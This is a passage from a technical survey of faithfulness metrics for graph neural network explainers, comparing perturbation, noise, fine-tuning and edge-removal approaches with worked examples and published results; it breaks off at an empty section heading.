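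Trained networks produce similar errors. On one BA-2motifs graph in the same paper, the planted pattern had a fidelity+ of −0.012 and a fidelity− of −0.036. A deliberately wrong explanation that contained no information about the label scored slightly better on both, with −0.010 and −0.052. The gap in fidelity− was much wider on a MUTAG molecule, with 0.627 for the correct chemical group and −0.030 for the wrong explanation.

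*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared real explainers with three artificial ones. "Truth" returns the known answer, "Inverse" reverses it, and "Random" gives every edge a random score. On a form of fidelity−, used to measure faithfulness, Random scored best on BA-2motifs and Inverse scored best on MNISTbin, two of the six data sets. The paper also found that the network's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, so the network labelled valid toxic fragments as harmless.

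These results don't prove that distribution shift is the cause. A network that relies on something other than the known answer would also perform poorly when given only that answer. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness score can't distinguish the two cases, which is their main reason for wanting another test.

### Filling the gap with noise

One option is to put random values where the evaluator would otherwise leave a gap, as RDT-Fidelity does for node features. The score is named after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed before the receiver can no longer reconstruct it well enough. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) introduced RDT-Fidelity together with an explainer that searches for explanations that score highly on it.

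An explanation *S* is here a set of nodes and features. The evaluator keeps the values in *S*, draws random values *Z* for everything else, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The score is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{RDT-fidelity}(S) = P_Z\left[\Phi\left(X \odot M_S + Z \odot (1 - M_S)\right) = \Phi(X)\right]$$

The mask $M_S$ is 1 for selected values and 0 for the others. Funke and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that adds up the features of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0. The usual test sets unselected features to 0, so even an empty explanation looks sufficient.

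Suppose each feature is a whole number from −2 to 3, with all six values equally likely, and missing features are filled in with random draws from these values. The empty explanation preserves class 1 in 76% of draws. An explanation made of two nodes whose values add up to 1 preserves it in 83%, and one made of two nodes whose values add up to 4 preserves it every time. If the missing features were set to zero instead, all three explanations would get a perfect score.

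Funke and colleagues call this independence from the rest of the input "stability", a word that usually means something else in GNN research. Their formula, 1/(1 + variance), also gives the top score of 1 to an explanation that never preserves the prediction, because its results don't vary. RDT-Fidelity avoids this by measuring how often the prediction is preserved.

RDT-Fidelity needs many model runs and a choice of noise. If the evaluator draws every feature independently, the resulting combinations, such as a document made of random words, may be as unfamiliar to the model as the gaps left by deletion. A more serious limit for graphs is that the noise replaces only features, not edges. In BA-2motifs all nodes have identical features, so noise drawn from the data would change nothing, and even an empty explanation would score 1. Noise from any other source would give the model features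 it has never seen. RDT-Fidelity therefore suits citation networks, where each document has its own words, better than graphs whose structure determines the label.

Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, judge an explanation by how well the prediction withstands changes to the rest of the graph. In the running example, if the model detects houses, its prediction should hold when an evaluator keeps the house fixed and rewires the chain. Keeping the chain fixed and rewiring the house would soon change the prediction. The graph keeps its normal size, which removes one source of unfamiliarity. But the changes need limits, because random rewiring could build a second house or a shape that never occurs in the data. An explanation that covers the whole graph also passes automatically, because nothing is left to change.

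*Towards Robust Fidelity* argues that the results of evaluations using adversarial perturbations (changes designed to flip a prediction) depend on random starting values, so two evaluators can get different scores for the same explanation.

The most recent proposal puts the noise into the messages between nodes. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, start from the observation that a mask makes messages smaller. If an edge has the weight $\rho$, masking multiplies its message *m* by $\rho$. Their alternative mixes the message with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

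$$\text{masking: } \tilde{m} = \rho\, m, \qquad \text{noise: } \tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

With $\rho = 0.58$, the attribution of the joining edge in the running example, masking leaves 34% of the message's squared length. The noisy version keeps all of it on average, with 58% from the message and 42% from the noise. Masking also affects the network as a whole. If all ten edges carry messages of equal length and an evaluator silences the four outside the house, the average squared length in that layer falls by 40%. (Silencing a message and deleting its edge are different operations, as Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show.)

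Luo and colleagues call this shrinkage scale drift and prove a lower bound for it that grows with the number of layers. The bound adds up the shrinkage in every layer, so it would grow even if each layer shrank equally. Their measurements are better evidence, because the gap between masked and original messages persisted or widened from layer to layer. They also applied masking and noise to identical explanations of two molecular tasks about rings and measured how far support for the original prediction fell:

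| Task | Explanation | Fall with masking | Fall with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | correct | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | correct | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

They conclude that much of the shift comes from masking itself, since it occurs even with correct explanations. That seems right, but noise isn't yet a substitute for masking in an evaluation. A fidelity score has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and the table shows that with noise, random explanations preserved the prediction about as well as correct ones.

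NICE is an explainer that learns how much of each message it must restore to recover the prediction, and scores each edge by its contribution to the recovery. On eight benchmarks with known answers, it improved recall, the share of correct edges found, by an average of 8.67% over the best competing explainer.

### Removing only a few edges

Robust Fidelity, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Fidelity*, keeps the altered graph close to the original. It starts from a definition of a good explanation that involves no cutting. Let $\Psi$ be the function that assigns each graph *G* its explanation, and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction. The explanation is good if

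$$I\left(\hat{Y};\, G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}\right) \le \zeta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \le s$$

*I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and the condition after the bar is that a graph contains the explanation. The first requirement is that, among graphs containing the explanation, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the prediction. The second is that explanations have at most *s* edges on average. If the model predicts "house" for every graph with a house, the house meets the first requirement with a mutual information of 0. The single edge 4–5 fails it, because practically every graph contains an edge and the prediction still depends on the rest of the graph.

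These comparisons are all between whole graphs, but the definition still can't always identify what the model used. Suppose again that every graph without a house is a plain chain, and that the model only checks for a node with three neighbours. Every graph with a house still gets the label "house", so the whole house satisfies the definition even though the model relies on just part of it. Only the size limit favours the smaller explanation.

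The paper also relates explanations of a model to explanations of the true labels. A classifier that always predicts the same class is easy to explain on any task, but explaining it reveals nothing about the labels. For accurate classifiers the two kinds of explanation are close, provided that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation. The mutual information with the true label then exceeds $\zeta$ by at most $h_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of classes and $h_b$ the entropy of an event with probability $\epsilon$. For two classes and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.08 bits.

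Computing this mutual information would require the probability of every possible graph, so the paper substitutes two scores based on random samples of edges:

$$\text{fidelity}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_c - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_c\right]$$

$$\text{fidelity}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_c - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_c\right]$$

Here *c* is the graph's true class, and $E_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability $\alpha$. The first score removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the rest. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph is unchanged and both scores are 0. The paper uses $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, with 50 samples per graph.

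At a rate of 0.1, a sample removes 0.6 of the six house edges on average, and 53% of samples remove none of them. The scores are therefore small and only useful for comparing explanations. On the BA-2motifs graph described earlier, the planted pattern correctly ranked above the wrong explanation on both scores. It scored 0.169 against 0.009 on the first, where higher is better, and 0.002 against 0.103 on the second, where lower is better.

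The paper's larger test used explanations of known quality, made by removing up to 90% of the correct answer's edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. The reference ranking orders these explanations by edit distance, the number of edge changes separating each from the correct answer. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between each score and this distance. As the distance grows, fidelity+ should fall and fidelity− should rise, so the ideal values are −1 and 1. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up messages without weighting them by the number of neighbours, unlike a graph convolutional network (GCN).

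| Network | Data set | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
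| GIN | BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

Random removal gives an almost perfect ranking in seven of the eight cases and an almost perfectly reversed one in the other. The paper suggests that the reversed ranking arose because GIN generalises poorly on Tree-Grid, where the task is to classify nodes in a tree with small grids attached. But GIN's test accuracy there was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. GIN may instead have recognised the nodes by something other than the grid's edges, in which case the reference ranking would be wrong. The reference ranking relies on the assumption that the network used the planted pattern. The paper bases this assumption on the networks' high accuracy, although the GCN's test accuracy on MUTAG was only 0.81.

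On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for fidelity+ became positive, and therefore misleading, once the removal rate $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. An evaluator working with real data has no correct explanations to use in finding a safe rate. The scores took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as ordinary fidelity, and they still favour the whole graph as an explanation, which the paper calls an inherent limitation.

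The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee for a narrower setting, in which each class has a motif that fixes the label. The classifier agrees with an ideal one with probability $(1/(d+1))^\delta$, where *d* is the number of edges that separate a graph from the nearest typical graph. With $\delta = 0.1$, agreement is 93% at one edge and 82% at six. The explainer returns the complete motif with probability *p* and otherwise returns nothing. Under the theorem, for very large graphs, very low removal rates and a small enough error, robust fidelity+ minus robust fidelity− rises with *p*, and so ranks explainers in the same order as the mutual information. The theorem does not cover explainers that return half a motif, although the experiments test them. The proof also shows only that a lower bound on the difference rises with *p*, not that the difference itself does.

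### Training the model on incomplete graphs

An evaluator can also train the model on incomplete graphs, rather than make the graphs more like its original training data. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), an earlier method for images, deletes the pixels that an explainer marks as important, retrains the network on the damaged images, and measures how much accuracy it loses. GInX-Eval applies this idea to graphs, but continues training the existing network instead of starting from scratch.

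The evaluator first collects explanations for all training and test graphs. For each share *t*, from 10% upwards in steps of 10%, the evaluator removes the top *t* of each explanation's edges, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. Two scores follow:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t)$$

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8} (1-t)\left[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\right]$$

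A high GInX score means that the network still classifies poorly without the removed edges after further training. EdgeRank is higher when accuracy drops early in the removal process. Suppose GInX starts at 0.05 and eventually reaches 0.50, the score for random guessing in a balanced two-class task. If one explainer's score reaches 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50 in the first three steps, its EdgeRank is 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.43. If another's score rises only between 70% and 80% removal, its EdgeRank is 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14.

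Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers on six graph-classification data sets, four real and two synthetic, and report that most explainers were no better than random in most cases. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer (which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the GNN) and most of the explainers that learn to generate explanations did better than the gradient methods. The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues favoured a simple gradient method on most measures, so how well gradient methods score depends heavily on the test.

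Amara and colleagues note that this procedure can miss an important edge when the evidence is redundant. Accuracy may hold while several related edges are removed one by one, then drop suddenly when the last is removed. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because each explainer needs its own fine-tuned networks. Testing twelve explainers and three artificial ones at nine levels would take 135 rounds of fine-tuning for each data set and architecture. Amara and colleagues therefore don't propose GInX-Eval as a routine metric, but recommend it for checking explainers and for testing whether a data set's supposed correct answers are informative to a network.

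The removal itself can also reveal a graph's class. Cutting out the house leaves four isolated nodes. If graphs without a house lose edges in a different pattern, the fine-tuned network can learn to treat isolated nodes as a sign that a house was there. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation gets a low score. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, make this criticism of ROAR, where the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class of an image.

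F-Fidelity prevents the leak by making the training damage random. The evaluator copies the network and fine-tunes the copy on inputs that have lost a random share of up to $\beta$ of their elements. One copy then serves all explainers. During the evaluation, the copy takes the place of the original network, and the evaluator removes random parts of the explanation or of the rest, as in Robust Fidelity. A cap keeps the damage within the range that the copy has practised on. In terms of edges, the removal rates are

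$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta\,|G|}{|S|}\right), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\left(\alpha^{-}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta\,|G|}{|G|-|S|}\right)$$

In the running example, a chosen rate of 0.5 would remove three of the six house edges. With $\beta = 0.1$ and ten edges in the graph, the cap reduces this to one.

The cap can also reveal how large the explanation should be. Suppose all house edges matter equally, the other edges don't matter, and the explainer ranks the edges correctly. An explanation of two to six edges then loses exactly one house edge in each sample. With seven or more, the lost edge may come from the chain, so the average score falls. The largest explanation before the fall has the same number of edges as the house. Zheng and colleagues prove a general form of this result under the idealised assumption that the explainer orders the elements by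 their Shapley values.

Their main experiments use images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect. They built the reference ranking by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from established methods, on the reasonable assumption that more noise makes an explanation worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the correlation between fidelity+ and this ranking should have been −1. With explanations from Grad-CAM, a popular method, it was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On sensor data for detecting boiler faults, the correlation for fidelity− should have been 1, and the four methods scored 0.22, 0.36, 0.53 and 0.86, in the same order. F-Fidelity was the best of the four in both cases, but it was still far from the ideal value on CIFAR-100.

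A single edge can decide a graph's label, a difficulty that rarely arises with photographs. If the task is to tell houses from rings, removing edge 2–3 from a house produces a ring, but the training example keeps the label "house". With one random edge missing from each ten-edge graph, a tenth of the house examples would train the copy to label a ring as a house. A smaller $\beta$ would make such errors less common, but it would also give the copy less training on incomplete graphs.

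### Whether the fine-tuned model is still the same model

The main objection to both methods is that they use one network to score an explanation of another. Suppose the original network recognises a house only by the triangle of its roof, and an explainer correctly returns edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. GInX-Eval removes the roof from all training graphs and fine-tunes the network. Node 5 still has three neighbours, which no node in a plain chain has, so the network can learn to use that instead. Accuracy recovers, and the roof gets a low score. The score correctly reflects that the data contain a second sign of a house, but it wrongly suggests that the original network did not rely on the roof.

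Amara and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is necessary because only fine-tuning can show whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the graphs were unfamiliar. The example suggests that fine-tuning resolves this ambiguity but introduces another, since a low score can mean either that the original network ignored the edges or that the fine-tuned one learned to do without them. GInX-Eval is more convincing as a test of whether edges carry information that the rest of the graph lacks, and used this way it can help validate a data set's correct answers.

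Zheng and colleagues defend F-Fidelity as fair and computationally efficient. They call the copy a surrogate and stress that its training doesn't depend on any explainer. This makes comparisons between explainers fairer, but it doesn't establish that the surrogate uses the same evidence as the original network. Removing random edges during training probably encourages a network to rely on several signs of a house instead of one. In their experiments, noisier versions of the original network's explanations usually scored worse on the surrogate, which would be unlikely if the two networks relied on unrelated evidence. But this test is coarse and could miss a shift from relying on the roof to relying on the whole house.

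The two camps also disagree about what an evaluator can do in practice. *Towards Robust Fidelity* rules out retraining because the model is usually a black box. Amara and colleagues say an advantage of fine-tuning is that it works for models available only through an online interface, but this requires the provider to let customers fine-tune the model. One way to avoid the problem is to remove random edges while training the original network, so that the deployed model has already been trained on incomplete graphs and needs no surrogate. The developer has to decide to do this before training, and it may change what the model learns.

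Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring an existing model's accuracy on randomly masked inputs. In their text experiments, the networks stayed accurate when words were missing, and ordinary fidelity ranked the explanations almost perfectly, which left little for fine-tuning to improve. The same check on a GNN takes only a few extra runs, although random masking is a milder test than removing a whole house motif.

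## Deleting an edge and silencing its message

Fidelity scores and most of their corrections depend on removing edges, which can be done in two ways. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on that edge, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues show that this choice can change an explanation's score, and sometimes which of two explanations scores better.

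### One node with three neighbours

Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, each with a weight of 1/3. Every message is 6, so the average is 6. Deleting two of the edges leaves one neighbour, whose message now has a weight of 1, so the result is still 6. If the messages on those two edges are suppressed instead, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3 and the result is 2. The two edges therefore seem irrelevant under deletion but responsible for two-thirds of the node's value under suppression.

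Both results are correct. Deleting the two edges shows what the model would compute if those relations didn't exist, which is what a chemist wants to know about a missing bond. Suppression is more useful to a developer tracing how the network reached its output, because it shows how much of the present computation passes through those edges.

Attention networks behave similarly, because the weights on a node's neighbours add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first edge raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, while silencing it leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. In a GCN, deleting edges can also change the weight of a node's message to itself. Deleting the six house edges of the running example isolates node 1 and raises the weight of its own message from 1/3 to 1. Silencing the same edges leaves that weight at 1/3, so the node has a much smaller value than after deletion.

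For networks that add up weighted messages, Di Mauro and colleagues derive the exact difference between the two results at node *v* in the first layer:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \left[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\right]\psi_{uv}$$

*E* is the set of all edges, *U* is the set of removed edges, $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from *u* to *v*, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight, which may depend on which edges are present. In the three-neighbour example, the difference between 6 and 2 is (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. All of it comes from the edges that the evaluator kept, because the removed edges' messages are absent in one case and zero in the other. A larger change in the kept edges' weights doesn't always make the difference larger, because positive and negative messages can cancel out.

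### When the two operations agree

Deletion and suppression always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a zero message must not change the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because that message still counts in the denominator. Second, the weight of each surviving message must not depend on which other edges are present.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, each node has the same features under both operations. If each node enters a layer with the same value under both, it sends the same messages. The second condition gives the surviving messages the same weights under both operations, and the first makes a silenced message equivalent to a missing one, so each node also leaves the layer with the same value. Neither operation removes nodes, so the readout receives identical inputs. The conditions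 are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that averages its messages and then multiplies by the number of neighbours breaks both conditions, but the effects cancel out.

Di Mauro and colleagues checked the result on untrained networks by trying every possible set of removed edges on a small irregular graph. The table gives the largest difference in logits between the two operations. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network converts it to a probability. GATv2 is a version of the graph attention network, and GraphSAGE is an architecture that can add or average messages.

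| Network | Zero messages have no effect | Weights don't depend on other edges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, average | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

The running example, in which each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, also meets both conditions. Silencing edge 5–6 would therefore give the same node values as deleting it.

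### What the software does

Papers rarely specify whether they delete edges or silence messages, so the choice often depends on the code. The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric gives the model the full list of edges and a mask. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, a layer multiplies each message by its mask value after computing it, but always leaves a node's message to itself at full strength. The library therefore measures fidelity by silencing messages, even when the mask contains only 0s and 1s. A researcher who deletes the same edges from the list before running a GCN computes a different quantity that is also called fidelity.

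Explainers also choose between deleting edges and silencing messages when they build their explanations. GNNExplainer, as Ying and colleagues defined it, multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, which also changes node degrees if the network computes them afterwards. The PyTorch Geometric version masks the messages after the network has computed the degrees. The name GNNExplainer can therefore refer to two methods that return different rankings.

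Some explainers use suppression by design. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) masks messages but takes the degrees from the unmasked graph. This choice makes a difference only when some mask values are below 1. The paper credits it with guaranteeing that the network's output stays exactly the same when every mask value is 1, but recomputing the degrees would give the same guarantee, because a mask of 1s doesn't change them.

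GraphMask takes a third approach and replaces dropped messages with a learned vector. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, explain that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few, and that many edges may matter only for normalisation. With a replacement value of 5, the node with three neighbours would get (6 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 5.3, instead of 6 or 2. This keeps the node's value close to normal, but the result depends on a vector the explainer learned in order to preserve the prediction.

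### Rankings tested under both operations

An explanation might score well partly because the explainer and the evaluator happen to use the same operation. Di Mauro and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients, which gradually turns the edges on from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. They produced one ranking by applying this change before the network computes degrees or attention, and another by applying it to the finished messages. They then scored both rankings under deletion and under suppression.

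The score is the area under a curve. The evaluator removes the top 10% of the ranking, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and records how far the logit of the originally predicted class falls. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area for the structural ranking (S) under message suppression (M), and so on for the other three combinations. Three quantities summarise the experiment:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

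$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under suppression. If both are positive, each ranking leads under the operation used to build it. The interaction *D* can be positive even when one of them is negative. For example, if $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$, the structural ranking leads under both operations, but by a larger margin under deletion.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification data sets and three architectures, though not every combination. For each combination tested, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds for each depth from two to five layers, and explained each network's predictions on up to 50 test graphs. They excluded the networks for the toxicity data set Tox21 because these made nearly the same prediction for every molecule. That left 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2.

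The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11, and each ranking won under its own operation in nine. The table shows six of them. BA-MultiShapes contains planted houses, grids and wheels, Reddit-Binary consists of social networks, and BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme. In Synth-Dist, every graph has two houses, and the label depends on the distance between them.

| Data set | Network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | *D* |
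|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, the message ranking did better under both operations. On BA-2motifs, the average interaction is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064, and the interaction varied with depth, from 0.43 for two-layer networks to −0.92 for four-layer ones.

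GIN served as a control because deleting an edge and silencing its message should give the same result there. Across nine data sets, the two logits always differed by less than 0.00001, which is small enough to be rounding error. This makes it unlikely that a programming mistake caused the differences in the other networks.

Unsurprisingly, a ranking built for one operation does well when an evaluator applies that operation. This matters when comparing explainers, because an evaluator who uses only deletion may favour methods built on deletion. It is unclear how much this affects published rankings, since the main experiment varied only one method.

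A smaller experiment with GNNExplainer gave weaker results, with both versions winning under their own operations in only four of the 11 combinations. The structural version clearly led under deletion in nine combinations, but the message version clearly led under suppression in only five. The rankings also varied between restarts, so Di Mauro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. When they separately scored the same GNNExplainer rankings under both operations, the scores clearly differed in seven combinations.

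Scores also depend on whether the output is measured as a logit or a probability. If a network's two logits fall from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, the predicted class's logit drops by 1 but its probability stays at 0.88. On BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer's rankings scored higher under suppression than under deletion when measured by the logit, but lower when measured by probability. For integrated gradients, the interaction on this data set became clearly positive when measured by probability.

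Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either operation is correct, or that a larger area means a better explanation. Deletion can create impossible molecules, and suppression can create internal states that never occurred in training, so neither avoids distribution shift. Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, and all three involved molecules. The researchers also chose the logit as the main output after an earlier run that was discarded, although before anyone had looked at the final results. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of operation can affect the outcome, but not of how often it does so elsewhere.

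### One edge, two arcs

A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed arcs, one for the message in each direction, so the ten edges of the running example become 20 arcs. Many explainers score the two arcs of an edge separately. An evaluator who removes the highest-ranked arcs may therefore silence the message from node 5 to node 6 but leave the message from 6 to 5. In a molecular graph, this would represent a bond in only one direction.

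For node 6, let *a* be the strength of the arc from 5 to 6 and *b* the strength of the arc from 6 to 5, both normally 1. After two rounds, node 6 has the value 5 + 4*a* + *ab*, or 10 on the intact graph. Removing the first arc lowers it by 5, and removing the second lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 5 rather than 6, because the message that travels from 6 to 5 and back uses both arcs. If only these two arcs vary, integrated gradients assigns them 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to the joint effect.

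Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their main experiment with each pair of arcs treated as one unit, scored by the sum of the two arcs' scores. Each ranking then performed best under its own operation in all 11 combinations. For the GCN on BA-2motifs, the interaction changed from an uncertain −0.263 to 0.332, with a 95% interval from 0.177 to 0.488. So an evaluator who grouped the arcs would have reached a different conclusion about the same networks.

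Adding the scores is only one way to combine them. *Illuminati* (2023), an explainer for cybersecurity, lets the user choose the function. If one edge has arc scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.6 and 0.6, the second ranks higher by sum or average, but the first ranks higher by maximum.

The unit can also be smaller than an arc. Gui and colleagues remove an arc from a single layer, so a two-layer network has 40 removable parts in the running example. Structural deletion can't target a single layer, because an edge missing from the input graph is missing from every layer.

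*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference matters for gradient methods. In a network without non-linear functions, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the effect of removing it from that layer, but this no longer holds when the same edge acts in several layers. If edge 5–6 has the same strength *w* in every layer, node 6 has the value 5 + 4*w* + *w*². The gradient at *w* = 1 is 6, but removing the edge lowers the value by only 5. The proof assumes that the network adds up its messages with fixed weights, so it doesn't establish which operation a gradient approximates in a GCN.

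### Graphs whose edges have a direction

In a molecule, grouping the two arcs makes sense because a bond has no direction. A payment has a direction, but researchers often add a reverse copy of every edge so that they can use a standard GCN. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, compared this practice with a normalisation that preserves direction. On DiLink-Motif, a synthetic data set they designed so that direction matters, preserving it raised the AUC (the chance that a correct edge gets a higher score than an incorrect one) from 0.793 to 0.914 for GNNExplainer and from 0.778 to 0.905 for PGExplainer. On BA-Shapes, where direction is irrelevant, GNNExplainer's AUC was 0.925 without direction and 0.926 with it.

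Sun and colleagues also prove that the best explanation of a given size on the directed graph contains at least as much information about the output as the best one on the undirected version. An explainer may not find that best explanation, however. The experiments also changed the network's input, so the gain on DiLink-Motif may reflect a better model as well as a better explanation. A network that isn't given the direction of payments can't use it, so a faithful explanation of that network shouldn't suggest that it did.

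Their results on real data are mixed and harder to interpret. Preserving direction improved most fidelity scores, but PGExplainer's fidelity− on Amazon product data got worse, rising from 0.227 to 0.364. The formulas printed in the paper also differ from the usual ones. The paper defines fidelity− as the drop in confidence when the explanation is removed, which is normally called fidelity+, yet it treats lower values as better. It defines fidelity+ as the gain in confidence when only the explanation remains. Under that definition, the reported fidelity+ of 0.989 would require an average confidence of at most 0.011 on the full graphs, so the experiments probably used the standard definitions.

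### What a fidelity report must specify

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting four details with every fidelity score: the operation that removes edges, the output measured, the target class and the unit removed. The target could be the class predicted on the full graph or the true class, and it should stay fixed as edges are removed. For the running example, a full description might be "the drop in the logit for 'house', the class predicted on the full graph, after structural deletion of six edges in both directions". If the explainer scores arcs separately, the report should also include the rule for combining those scores, and if the removal affects only some layers, the report should list those layers.

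For GIN with sum aggregation, deleting an edge and silencing its message give the same result, so one operation is enough. For other networks, the evaluator should choose the operation that fits the purpose of the explanation, or use both if the purpose doesn't favor either. Using both doubles the number of model runs but requires no retraining.

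## Explanations that score as faithful without explaining the model

An explanation can get a good fidelity score without showing how the model reached its prediction. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that faithfulness metrics can contradict each other, and that for some ordinary GNNs a perfectly faithful explanation is just the entire input. Even self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it, can select one that has nothing to do with the label and still predict accurately.

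### One explanation, two verdicts

Most faithfulness metrics fit one template. To test whether an explanation *S* is sufficient, the evaluator draws altered graphs $G'$ that all contain *S* and averages how far the output moves:

$$\text{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_S}\left[d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)\right]$$

The metrics differ in the measure of change *d* and in the distribution $p_S$, which determines the altered graphs. A necessity test has the same form but alters the explanation and keeps the rest of the graph.

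Suppose a model gives "house" a probability of 0.90 whenever the graph contains a complete house and 0.12 otherwise. An explainer returns the house without its floor, which leaves five edges. On those edges alone the output is 0.12, so fidelity−, which tests sufficiency, is 0.78, a very poor score. Robust Fidelity's version of the test keeps the five edges and a random 90% of the others. The floor is kept in 90% of the samples, so the average drop is 0.1 × 0.78, or about 0.08, which is close to passing.

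Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can be as large as *d* allows. An explanation that is perfectly sufficient under one metric can score badly under a second, if the second puts all its weight on a graph that contains the explanation but gets a very different prediction. A bank that has to certify its explanations could therefore choose the metric that scores them highest, so the researchers argue that it should have to disclose the metric's settings.

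Their experiment is less conclusive than the proof. They scored three GNNs with built-in subgraph selection, on graphs from a different distribution than the training data. When the alterations included swapping in parts of other graphs, CIGA scored highest, with 85 out of 100 to LECI's 83. LECI led 88 to 86 when the evaluator only removed edges. But CIGA's first score had a standard deviation of 9 points across training runs, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

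### Necessity scores that ignore surplus edges

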